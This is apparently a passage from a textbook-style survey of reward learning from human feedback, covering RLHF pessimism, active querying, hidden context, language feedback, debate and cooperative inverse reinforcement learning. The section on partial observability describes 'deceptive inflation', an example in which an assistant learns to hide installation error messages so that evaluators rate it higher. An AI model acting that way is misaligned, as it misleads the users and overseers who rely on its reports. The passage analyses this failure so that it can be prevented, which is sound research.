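When comparisons are limited, it matters which outcomes people have compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a machine that receives a prompt and chooses a response. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The machine has to learn the weights from n comparisons.

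The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose someone values tea one unit more than either coffee or cocoa. The machine has 10,000 comparisons of tea with coffee but only one of tea with cocoa, in which the person had a 27% chance of picking cocoa. If they did, maximum likelihood places cocoa as far above tea as the designer's limits allow, and the machine serves cocoa, even after another million comparisons of tea with coffee.

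Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism instead, which resembles the worst-case planning in inverse reward design. The machine scores each policy under the worst set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data. Suppose we measure scores relative to tea, and no two drinks can differ by more than 3. Tea then scores 0, coffee about −1 and cocoa perhaps −3, so the machine serves tea.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic machine's loss compared with the best policy is at most

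(A / γ) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × K

This version applies when the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights could vary. A is a constant. The factor γ shrinks as the possible range of rewards grows, because people's answers then become nearly certain and reveal little about the size of a difference in reward. K measures how poorly the comparisons cover the responses that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, but if K is ten times as large, the machine needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

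Without pessimism, the loss may not shrink as n grows. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the maximum likelihood machine loses at least 0.1 on average for every n greater than 1, while the pessimistic machine's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They also show that no method can improve on pessimism by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage.

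Pessimism doesn't supply the missing comparisons, so the cautious machine will keep serving tea even if the person loves cocoa. The theorem still holds if we replace the best policy with any other policy on both sides of the guarantee, so the machine is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues see the same idea in the training of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI language model, where a penalty kept the trained model close to the original one. Their exact algorithm may not be practical when the reward model is a neural network.

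A reward model can also look accurate in testing and still lead to large losses. Suppose 99.9% of the test cases involve a drink worth 5, which the model scores correctly. The other 0.1% involve a drink worth −4, which it scores at 6. The average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, but a machine that maximises the learned reward will serve the bad drink every time and lose 9 compared with serving the good one. An average error below 0.009 would rule this out, but if the bad drink appeared in one test case in a million, the error would have to be below 0.000009. Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved in general that a low average error ensures low regret only if it is low enough for the data distribution.

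One remedy is to keep asking people for comparisons during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this online RLHF, as opposed to offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons. Once the machine starts serving the bad drink, new comparisons will include it, and people can reject it.

### Choosing the next question

A machine that can ask more questions must choose which ones are worth a person's time. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a comparison is most informative when the two options differ greatly in their features and the answer is hard to predict. For fixed features, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the answers. This is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%, so the first comparison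 is about 25 times as informative as the second. The machine can also choose whom to ask, since some people answer more reliably than others.

But an unpredictable answer can still be uninformative. If the robot offers two identical white mugs, it can't predict which one the person will take, and the choice won't help it learn what they like. The machine should therefore choose questions by expected information gain, the amount by which it expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function. The original RLHF method used a rough substitute. It trained several reward models and selected the comparisons on which their predictions differed most, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes. This rule would usually pass over the identical mugs, because the models would all predict an even choice.

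Information about the reward function may have no practical use. Once a robot is sure that someone prefers tea to coffee, asking how much they prefer it won't change which drink the robot serves. The robot can instead ask about whatever could most reduce its regret.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, Reinforcement Learning Conference 2025) compares these two aims. The machine knows how the environment works and asks an expert for demonstrations from starting states it chooses. The expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β.

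Bajgar and colleagues show that asking about the state with the most value at risk can be a mistake. Suppose a machine first chooses between two actions worth +2 and −2, and then between two worth +10 and −10, without knowing which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, it could fall short by 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the first state and by 10 from the second. Under an earlier rule by Brown and colleagues, it would therefore ask about the first state. If the machine is equally likely to start in either state, asking about the first lowers its expected regret, as Bajgar and colleagues calculate it, from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second lowers it to 1, because most of the risk in the first state came from the choice that follows.

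The PAC-EIG rule is designed to find a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its regret should be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For each state and action, the machine considers how much better that action might be than the one it currently plans to take, and classifies this shortfall as zero, acceptably small, or too large. It then requests the demonstration it expects to be most informative about these classifications. A second rule, Reward-EIG, selects demonstrations for what they reveal about the reward function itself.

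Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no policy meets the standard, there is a state where one more demonstration has an expected information gain of at least

δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (8|A|³|S|)

where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The machine's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by this amount gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations. The limit is very loose. With two states, two actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it comes to about 52,000. The theorem establishes that the questions will eventually be enough, but gives little idea of how many a real system would need.

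Far fewer demonstrations were enough in the experiments, which used simulated experts in grid worlds, with 16 random instances of each type. One world contained a "jail" that the agent could never leave. A 2023 rule that selected for unpredictable behaviour chose the jail for every query and yielded nothing useful, because all actions there were equally good. Both new rules produced an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 instances.

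Much of the environment didn't matter for the task in a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starting states. There, PAC-EIG reached zero regret by the fiftieth query and did much better than the rules based on information about the whole reward function. In an 8 × 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two new rules performed about equally well, and Brown and colleagues' rule roughly matched them. Choosing queries to reduce regret therefore seems most valuable when the machine can ignore much of its environment.

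### Explaining what the question is about

Asking for another demonstration may not give the machine the information it lacks if the person doesn't know what the machine is unsure of. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup.

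One response model gives each feature its own rationality parameter βᵢ as well as a reward weight θᵢ. The probability of a demonstration depends on the product βᵢθᵢ, which is zero if the person doesn't care about the feature (θᵢ = 0) or pays no attention to it (βᵢ = 0). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, and compares this variation with that in simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore each feature. A language model first removes features that probably don't matter for the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take that feature into account. When learning from these, it gives the named feature a high βᵢ and the others a low one. In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more,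 this generally recovered the reward function better than asking about random features.

Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations on twelve people who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person demonstrated two tasks, three times each, under each of three kinds of request.

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in normalised reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
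|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation differed significantly from the other two requests in reward, but not in workload or preference. The gain in reward depended on giving the named feature more weight in learning. Without that weighting, the explanation condition also came out negative, at −0.017. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by telling the machine how to interpret the demonstrations. That is still a real advantage, since a robot that gives no guidance doesn't know which feature the person was thinking about. But the explanations always named the correct feature, so the study with people didn't test whether the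 robot could find it.

### Answers that depend on something hidden

The Bradley-Terry model assumes one reward function behind all the answers, but in practice developers pool answers from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the machine's data, such as who answered, what instructions they followed or what mood they were in.

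They prove that with unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, the learned reward function ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, while 40% prefer coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea:

| Option | Share preferring it to tea | To coffee | To cocoa | Average |
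|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Coffee | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Cocoa | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The machine learns that coffee is best, although a majority prefers tea to each of the other drinks. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that wins every head-to-head vote. If the designers had left cocoa out of the comparisons, tea would have won.

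The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the tea drinkers claimed to prefer cocoa to coffee, coffee's average would fall to 40% and cocoa's would rise to 50%, so tea would win with 60%.

A majority vote might not give the best result either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on paying for college. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but users prefer the answer without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

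A better algorithm could not solve this from the comparisons alone. If the information were worth only 1 to low-income students, including it would be worth −0.6 on average, yet everyone would give the same answers as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method will, in some case, rank options incorrectly by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons, when context is hidden. Their model assumes that people answer without error given their context, so the answers can't be used to tell how strongly each person feels. The ranking is correct if the hidden differences act like independent random noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option.

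Their remedy is to learn a range of possible values for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset in which people had judged half of the pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's data didn't include which criterion was used. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together, a sign that the combined data lacked information that had affected the judgments.

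The researchers then used the low end of each range as the score, a cautious choice similar to pessimism. They tested it on "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of these prompts. The best cautious version did so for 13.4%, but was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model). This safeguard is useful when disagreement is a sign of danger. It wouldn't help the low-income students, because users disagree about the grant and a cautious chatbot might therefore avoid it.

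### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The human may also lack information. Lang and colleagues study people who see only part of each of two trajectories and compare them by what they believe probably happened. The standard method treats their answers as judgements of what actually happened. If a given trajectory always produces the same observations, a machine trained this way on unlimited comparisons learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

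The main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Leaving the system untouched is worth 0. When users see no error message, they think there is a 90% chance that the assistant changed nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. They therefore value seeing no error message at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6 and prefer it to a visible error about 99% of the time, so the assistant learns to hide its errors.

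Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy makes people overestimate its results more than they would overestimate those of the optimal policy. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the policy accepts worse results to stop people from underestimating them, for example by filling a log with needless detail. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to the evaluators but isn't truly optimal must show at least one of these faults. The proof again assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

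Their remedy is to include the human's beliefs in the response model. The machine would then know that a clean log stands for a mixture of two outcomes. If u is the value of an untouched system and h the value of a hidden failure, the answers reveal that

0.9u + 0.1h = −0.6

This is consistent with the true values of 0 and −6, but also with −1 and +3, which would make hiding failures a good idea. A second kind of log could identify the true values. If users who saw it thought the two outcomes were equally likely and valued it at −3, only the true values would satisfy both equations. Lang and colleagues prove a general result: when the machine knows the human's beliefs, comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and a set of changes called the ambiguity. The ambiguity sometimes vanishes, but it can also be large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

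In small experiments, modelling people's limited view improved the machine's performance, and another theorem gives some reassurance when the model of their beliefs is slightly wrong. But the designers still need to know what people believe when they see a clean log, and can't infer it from the comparisons without further assumptions.

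## Learning from natural language

When a robot asks which of two routes is better, its designers have already decided what each answer means. In ordinary conversation, the machine has to learn what people mean at the same time as what they want. Kosoy called this informal communication. It raises a familiar ambiguity, because different combinations of meanings and wants can explain the same words.

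Suppose a visitor asks the kitchen robot for "cha" every morning. The robot thinks the visitor is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and that the word is equally likely to mean either. If the visitor honestly names the drink they want, then either they want tea and "cha" means tea, or they want coffee and "cha" means coffee. Hearing the word repeatedly doesn't help the robot learn which drink to make. The same problem arose with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, because a change in the planner could cancel a change in the reward function.

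A shared convention, such as a dictionary entry, would establish what "cha" means. The robot could also act on a guess and observe the result. Suppose it brings tea, which the visitor would drink with probability 0.9 if they wanted tea and 0.2 if they wanted coffee. If they drink it, the probability that they wanted tea rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82, and so does the probability that "cha" means tea. The robot can use this updated estimate with the next visitor.

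A language model trained on human text would start with a good guess about what "cha" means, because many people have written it to mean tea. But such a prior describes general usage, and a particular speaker may mean something else. Some British people call their evening meal "tea", so a robot would misunderstand them if it brought a drink when they asked for tea at six.

### Instructions and descriptions

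A machine can learn more from a remark than its literal content. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, we usually conclude that she didn't eat them all. The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model from cognitive science, explains this inference in three steps. A literal listener knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener infers the speaker's meaning from that choice.

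Suppose Alice is equally likely to have eaten one, two or all three of three cookies. "Some" is true in every case, but "all" is true only if she ate three. A literal listener would therefore give the case where she ate three a probability of 1/3 after hearing "some" and 1 after hearing "all". If she did eat three, a speaker who chooses between the words in proportion to these probabilities would say "some" only a quarter of the time. In the other two cases, the speaker would have to say "some". For a listener who takes this into account, hearing "some" lowers the probability that Alice ate all three from 1/3 to 0.25 / 2.25 = 1/9.

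*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies this to rewards. Its speaker chooses among utterances according to the formula for reward-rational choice, valuing each utterance by the reward it would bring the listener.

In their example, a guide advises someone picking mushrooms. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of one feature. Suppose green is worth 2, blue −2, spots 1, stripes −1 and everything else 0. The learner's first patch contains a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one. Each later patch contains three mushrooms drawn at random from the nine possible ones. A learner whose advice doesn't apply to a patch picks at random.

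| Patches the learner will visit | Total reward after "Take the spotted red one" | Total reward after "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

The description doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it helps in about three quarters of later patches. Sumers and colleagues call the number of patches the horizon and use it to represent how independently the machine will act. Instructions suit a closely supervised machine, while descriptions are better for one that will face many situations alone. A guide can also describe a poisonous mushroom that isn't there, which nobody could safely demonstrate.

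What a machine should infer from a guide's words depends on the guide's horizon, meaning how far ahead the guide is thinking. A guide who thinks only about the present patch may recommend the spotted red mushroom because the other two are worse. A machine that assumes the guide is thinking far ahead could overestimate the mushroom's value. Sumers and colleagues therefore have the machine infer the horizon and the reward function together. An instruction suggests a short horizon, and a description suggests a long one.

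They tested the model on 99 people who each advised 28 imaginary tourists. Most people gave instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips. The table shows how well simulated listeners did with this advice. For comparison, someone who knew every value would average 1.75 per patch.

| Listener | Average reward in a new patch |
|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a fixed horizon | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the horizon |
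| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, because people didn't follow the theory exactly. The model predicted that guides would exaggerate, for example by saying spots were worth 2, but people often preferred a true statement that would earn the tourist less.

The guides chose their utterances from menus, and Sumers and colleagues assume that speaker and listener both know what every word means. Their results are therefore good evidence about how people choose what to say, but they don't show that a machine can learn what the words mean.

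### Preferences in ordinary sentences

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) used free text in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. In their example, a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. The choice of flight could mean that the customer likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, but naming the airline suggests that they like JetBlue.

In their response model, the probability of an utterance u in a situation M is

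P(u | r, M) = α × P_action(u | r, M) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | r)

The first term describes a speaker who only wants to pick out the best flight on offer, and the second describes one who wants to convey their general preferences. The weight α sets the balance between them.

Suppose the customer likes either JetBlue or expensive flights, with equal probability. Either "JetBlue" or "expensive" would identify the flight, so a speaker who only wanted to identify it would use each word half the time. A speaker describing their preferences would mention the feature they like 80% of the time. With α = 0.5, a customer who likes JetBlue says "JetBlue" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and one who likes expensive flights says it with probability 0.35. After hearing "JetBlue", the machine raises its probability that the customer likes JetBlue from 0.5 to 0.65. With α = 1 it would stay at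 0.5, and with α = 0 it would rise to 0.8.

Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 utterances from pairs of people playing a booking game, in which one player knew a set of preferences and the other had to book suitable flights. They measured how often a machine could use the utterances to pick the best of three new flights. A machine that used only the flights people referred to was right 52.8% of the time, and one that used only their descriptions of preferences was right 57.8%. Combining the two gave 59.1%, compared with 33% for guessing.

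The descriptions helped most at the beginning because people tended to mention what mattered most to them. People's flight choices became more useful later because each new choice gave evidence about every feature, while people kept mentioning the same few in their descriptions.

The machine learned the code from examples in which the researchers already knew the speaker's reward function, much as Shah and colleagues learned a planner from tasks with known goals. These examples let the machine learn the code without having to infer the objective at the same time, but they are hard to find outside an experiment. The players were also describing preferences the researchers had given them, and people may find it harder to describe their own.

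### A regret bound for language feedback

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study a machine that acts, receives feedback in words and acts again. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the machine never sees the reward. The machine has a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a text, such as "this person likes strong tea", that determines the reward for every action and the feedback that action would produce.

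The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is in the set, and the machine can work out what reward any hypothesis gives to any action.
- The machine has a verifier, which takes an action, a comment and a hypothesis and returns a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if they are consistent. If the robot serves weak tea and hears "stronger, please", the verifier should give a positive loss to "likes weak tea" and 0 to "likes strong tea".
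- The feedback is unbiased, which means that no hypothesis has a lower average loss than the true one, whatever the machine does.

The machine only needs to identify which hypotheses a comment such as "stronger, please" counts against. It doesn't need a complete response model that gives the probability of the person making that comment.

Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses whose average loss is close to the lowest. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. This optimism is the opposite of the pessimism Zhu and colleagues recommend for a fixed set of comparisons. It works here because the machine receives a comment on whatever it tries.

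The machine learns faster when the comments are more informative. Xu and colleagues measure how informative they are with the transfer eluder dimension, d. An action depends on a set of earlier actions if any two hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the feedback on those actions also assign nearly the same reward to the new action. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on the ones before it. Roughly, it counts how many times the machine could still be wrong about an action's reward after using all the earlier feedback.

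Suppose someone has in mind a recipe with L steps and n options for each step, and only the exact recipe earns a reward. The table shows how d grows under different kinds of feedback, ignoring constants.

| What the feedback reveals | Order of d | With 6 steps and 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole recipe is right | n^L | 1,000,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | n × L | 60 |
| The first mistake and its correction | L | 6 |
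| The whole correct recipe | 1 | 1 |

Over T rounds, the regret of HELiX is at most of the order

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √d

ignoring logarithmic factors in T. N is the number of hypotheses the machine needs to represent the whole set closely, counting those that the verifier treats alike as one. The average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's loss is a squared error between the reward a comment indicates and the reward a hypothesis predicts, the total grows only with √T, and four times as many rounds are enough.

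Xu and colleagues also prove that if the verifier can detect any difference in reward from the feedback, d is no larger than the corresponding measure for a machine that observes the rewards directly. But a large d doesn't always mean a problem is hard. If every comment gives the best action and nothing else about the rewards, d can be infinite, yet HELiX stops exploring as soon as it receives the answer.

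The setting has no states, so a bad action incurs a loss of at most 1 and does not affect later rounds. An optimistic machine tries any action recommended by a hypothesis it has not ruled out, which would be reckless if a mistake could do lasting damage.

The theorem also assumes that the machine can already interpret language well enough to learn an objective from it, and doesn't show how the machine could acquire that ability. The verifier may misread individual comments as long as its errors don't favour a false hypothesis on average. If they can favour one by up to Δ, the bound gains a term of order √Δ in every round. With Δ = 0.01, that is about 0.1 per round, and more feedback doesn't reduce it. A verifier that took every "not bad" as a complaint might rule out the true hypothesis.

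In experiments, a language model proposed the hypotheses, filtered them and scored the actions. This version of HELiX outperformed ordinary step-by-step prompting in the games Battleship and Minesweeper. The feedback concerned a hidden board, which is much easier to describe accurately than a person's wishes. The proof also doesn't cover a language model's approximations.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) relies less on the machine's first interpretation. Its method, TRACE, looks for outputs that satisfy hidden constraints and treats each constraint it extracts from a comment as a proposal to test. If someone says a film was "too slow", for example, the machine might infer that they want a shorter film and test this with another recommendation before committing to it. In a film recommendation task, one version succeeded 73% of the time within 20 attempts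 and 86% within 60, compared with at most 42% and 48% for the prompting methods tested. It also handled deliberately corrupted interpretations better than a method that accumulated them without testing, provided it could reliably detect false proposals.

### Learning by teaching

Kosoy's proposal for learning from language also tests interpretations by their consequences, but the machine does so by giving advice. Learning By Teaching involves a machine and two people, an advisor and an operator. The machine can choose among three modes at any moment:

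1. The advisor talks to the operator, and the operator acts. The machine watches.
2. The machine takes the advisor's place and talks to the operator, who still acts.
3. The machine takes the operator's place and acts directly.

All three see what happens in the environment. At first the machine doesn't know what the advisor's words mean, but it can observe how the operator responds to them. If the operator permanently changes their behaviour after some advice, the machine can take this as a sign that the advice was useful.

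The protocol is meant to overcome the limit of demonstration that Kosoy illustrated with the bet against Kasparov. If a machine could whisper winning moves to the woman, it would learn much more from whether she then accepted the bet.

Kosoy's own example is the graph isomorphism problem. The operator receives two networks of points and links and has to match their points so that the links correspond. If one network has the links A–B, B–C and C–D, and the other has 1–3, 3–2 and 2–4, then matching A with 1, B with 3, C with 2 and D with 4 works. Checking a proposed match is easy even for large networks, but finding one may be too hard for the operator.

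A machine that only watched the operator fail might never work out what the task was. The operator may have wanted to match the networks, or to find the longest path through each. The machine can instead solve each plausible task, propose the answers and see which one the operator endorses. It can then do the task alone. The operator has to recognise a good answer, but doesn't have to find one or describe the problem.

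Some advice might also manipulate the operator or lead to irreversible damage, and in the third mode the machine could cause such damage itself. Kosoy suggests that the machine learn from the two people which advice and actions are safe, using the delegation methods described later. Roughly, it would give only advice that a human advisor might have given. She later decided that this was not enough protection, because a human advisor could give every argument for a position and none against it.

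### The debate variant

Kosoy's remedy, Learning By Teaching, assumes that people act nearly optimally when they receive optimal advice, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that they do so on their own. The debate variant assumes that people act nearly optimally after hearing two debaters, at least one of whom gives optimal advice. This allows for people who would be misled by hearing only one side, but it also requires them to recognise the better advice when a skilled opponent argues against it.

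Kosoy puts the assumption into the machine's prior, so a single machine can predict how the human would act after a debate without needing an actual debate. The machine could simulate the debate, or choose another strategy if that led to a better result under the same assumptions. She briefly sketches a proof that this works for any protocol with several machines.

She also compares debate with interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. An ordinary interactive proof must protect the verifier from any dishonest prover, whereas a debate has to reach the right answer only if at least one side is honest. For example, two debaters who disagree about who would win a complicated board game with perfect play can settle it by playing the game, and the verifier only has to check the moves and the result. By this argument, debate can handle every problem in PSPACE,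 the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

This result concerns an ideal verifier who never misjudges a move, so it doesn't show that people judge arguments about their own interests correctly. Kosoy presented both forms of Learning By Teaching as research directions, without a regret bound for either. The bounds she has proved for delegation apply to simpler protocols.

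### When people can't say what they value

A common objection to this approach is that people can't reliably say what they value, even with careful prompting. They may give answers that protect their self-image, or contradict themselves about situations far from everyday experience. A machine that asks about whatever it is most unsure of may also ask the hardest questions and treat people's confident guesses as strong evidence.

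One reply is to treat statements as evidence and combine them with other channels, as Lin and colleagues did. But if a wish to look healthy affects both what someone says and what they order in front of others, the two are not independent, and the order adds little evidence beyond the statement.

What people say can also conflict with what they do. Ana may say she wants to be rested and still stay up until two. Her words support her friends' view that she gives in to temptation, but only if we assume she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to speech too, since what a person would say is part of their policy. A planner that reverses Ana's goals can produce the same sentences and the same late nights.

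## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

People can choose actions for their effect on an observer, just as the guides who advised mushroom pickers chose their words for their effect on the listener. Someone who knows that a robot is watching might make coffee slowly, hold up each ingredient and open the cupboard with the spare beans, though none of this gets the coffee made sooner. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misinterpret this behaviour because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

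*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the human and the machine as two players who receive the same reward, although only the human knows the reward function. The machine always tries to increase the human's reward, and gets better at this as it learns what the human wants. This avoids the fault in which a machine infers a coffee drinker's reward function, adopts it as its own and tries to drink coffee.

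Researchers also call this an assistance game. In a 2021 interview with AI risk podcast host Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell described the 2016 model as the simplest kind of assistance game. He also counts inverse reward design and the off-switch game, in which the human can shut the machine down, as assistance games. A machine that can hand a decision back to a human is also playing an assistance game, in which handing over the decision is one of its actions.

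### The parts of the game

The game adds a second player and a hidden parameter to a Markov decision process. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a human and a robot who cook together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and can't tell the robot which.

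| Component | What it is | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world | How much of each ingredient the players have prepared |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the machine | Prepare one unit of any ingredient, or wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | The amounts rise by what the players prepared |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is true | Sandwich or soup |
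| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 1 for completing the right dish, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ | Nothing prepared, and both dishes equally likely |
| γ | The discount rate | Earlier meals count for more |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. The human sees both, and the machine sees only the state. At each step, the players observe the current state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. The machine's policy may use the whole history of states and actions, but not the rewards, because they could reveal θ.

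The human teaches and the machine learns whenever doing so raises the reward they share, though the rules don't require either. The human's actions are the information channel, and the human's policy is the response model. In earlier sections the designer had to assume a response model, but here the designer derives it by solving the game.

### Turning two players into one

A solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Such pairs are usually very hard to compute in cooperative games, because each player has private observations and must reason about what the other has seen. General algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game is easier because θ is the only private information.

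A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a rule, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich". The human applies the rule to the true θ. The coordinator sees the resulting action and updates the probability of each θ by Bayes' rule.

The problem now has a single decision-maker in a partly hidden world, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Each hidden state combines a state of the world with a value of θ, so a game with 100 states and two dishes becomes a POMDP with 200 hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match the value of any pair of policies in the original game. Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state, the machine's belief about θ and, for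 the human, θ itself. The machine doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

The reduction has several requirements:

- The human knows θ. This excludes the film viewer who is still finding out which genres they like.
- θ never changes.
- Both players start from the same prior P₀. Otherwise the human would misjudge what the machine concludes from each action.
- Both players see the full state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) points out that earlier analyses assumed this, and drops the assumption, which raises the question of whether the machine might interfere with what the human sees.
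- The players agree on the pair of policies before the human learns θ, and then both follow it.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose a robot can bring tea or coffee, and the human can only tap the table once or twice. "One tap means tea" and "one tap means coffee" are equally good conventions. If the human follows the first and the robot follows the second, the robot brings the wrong drink every time. The players' agreement on a convention supplies the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows can't come from behaviour.

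Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the choice between equally good pairs of policies to later work, and acknowledge that nobody can program a human to follow a computed policy. Their theorem describes how well a perfectly coordinated human and machine could do, but doesn't guarantee how well a machine will do with a person it meets for the first time.

Researchers have since begun to study whether the players can learn good policies through repeated play. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, in which the human sees something hidden in each round and the machine sees only the human's actions. They measure "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward and what the best joint policies would have earned in hindsight.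 They also prove that it is hard to do better than a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the players share a string of random numbers, which is itself a small amount of advance coordination, regret can grow at the near-optimal rate of √T over T rounds.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper includes an example small enough to solve by hand. A human wants paperclips and staples, but the machine doesn't know how much the human values each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

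A human acting alone would earn 2θ from two paperclips, 2(1 − θ) from two staples and 1 from one of each. Two paperclips are best if θ is above ½, and two staples are best if θ is below ½. All three options tie when θ is exactly ½, so making one of each is never strictly best.

If the machine expects the human to choose this way and sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ lies between ½ and 1, with an average of ¾. The machine can plan with this average, as it can with the centroid of a feasible reward set. Making 90 paperclips would then be worth 67.5 and making 50 of each would be worth 50, so it makes 90 paperclips.

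| The human makes | The machine's average θ | The machine makes | Total value of everything made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | ¾ | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| One of each | ½ | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | ¼ | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

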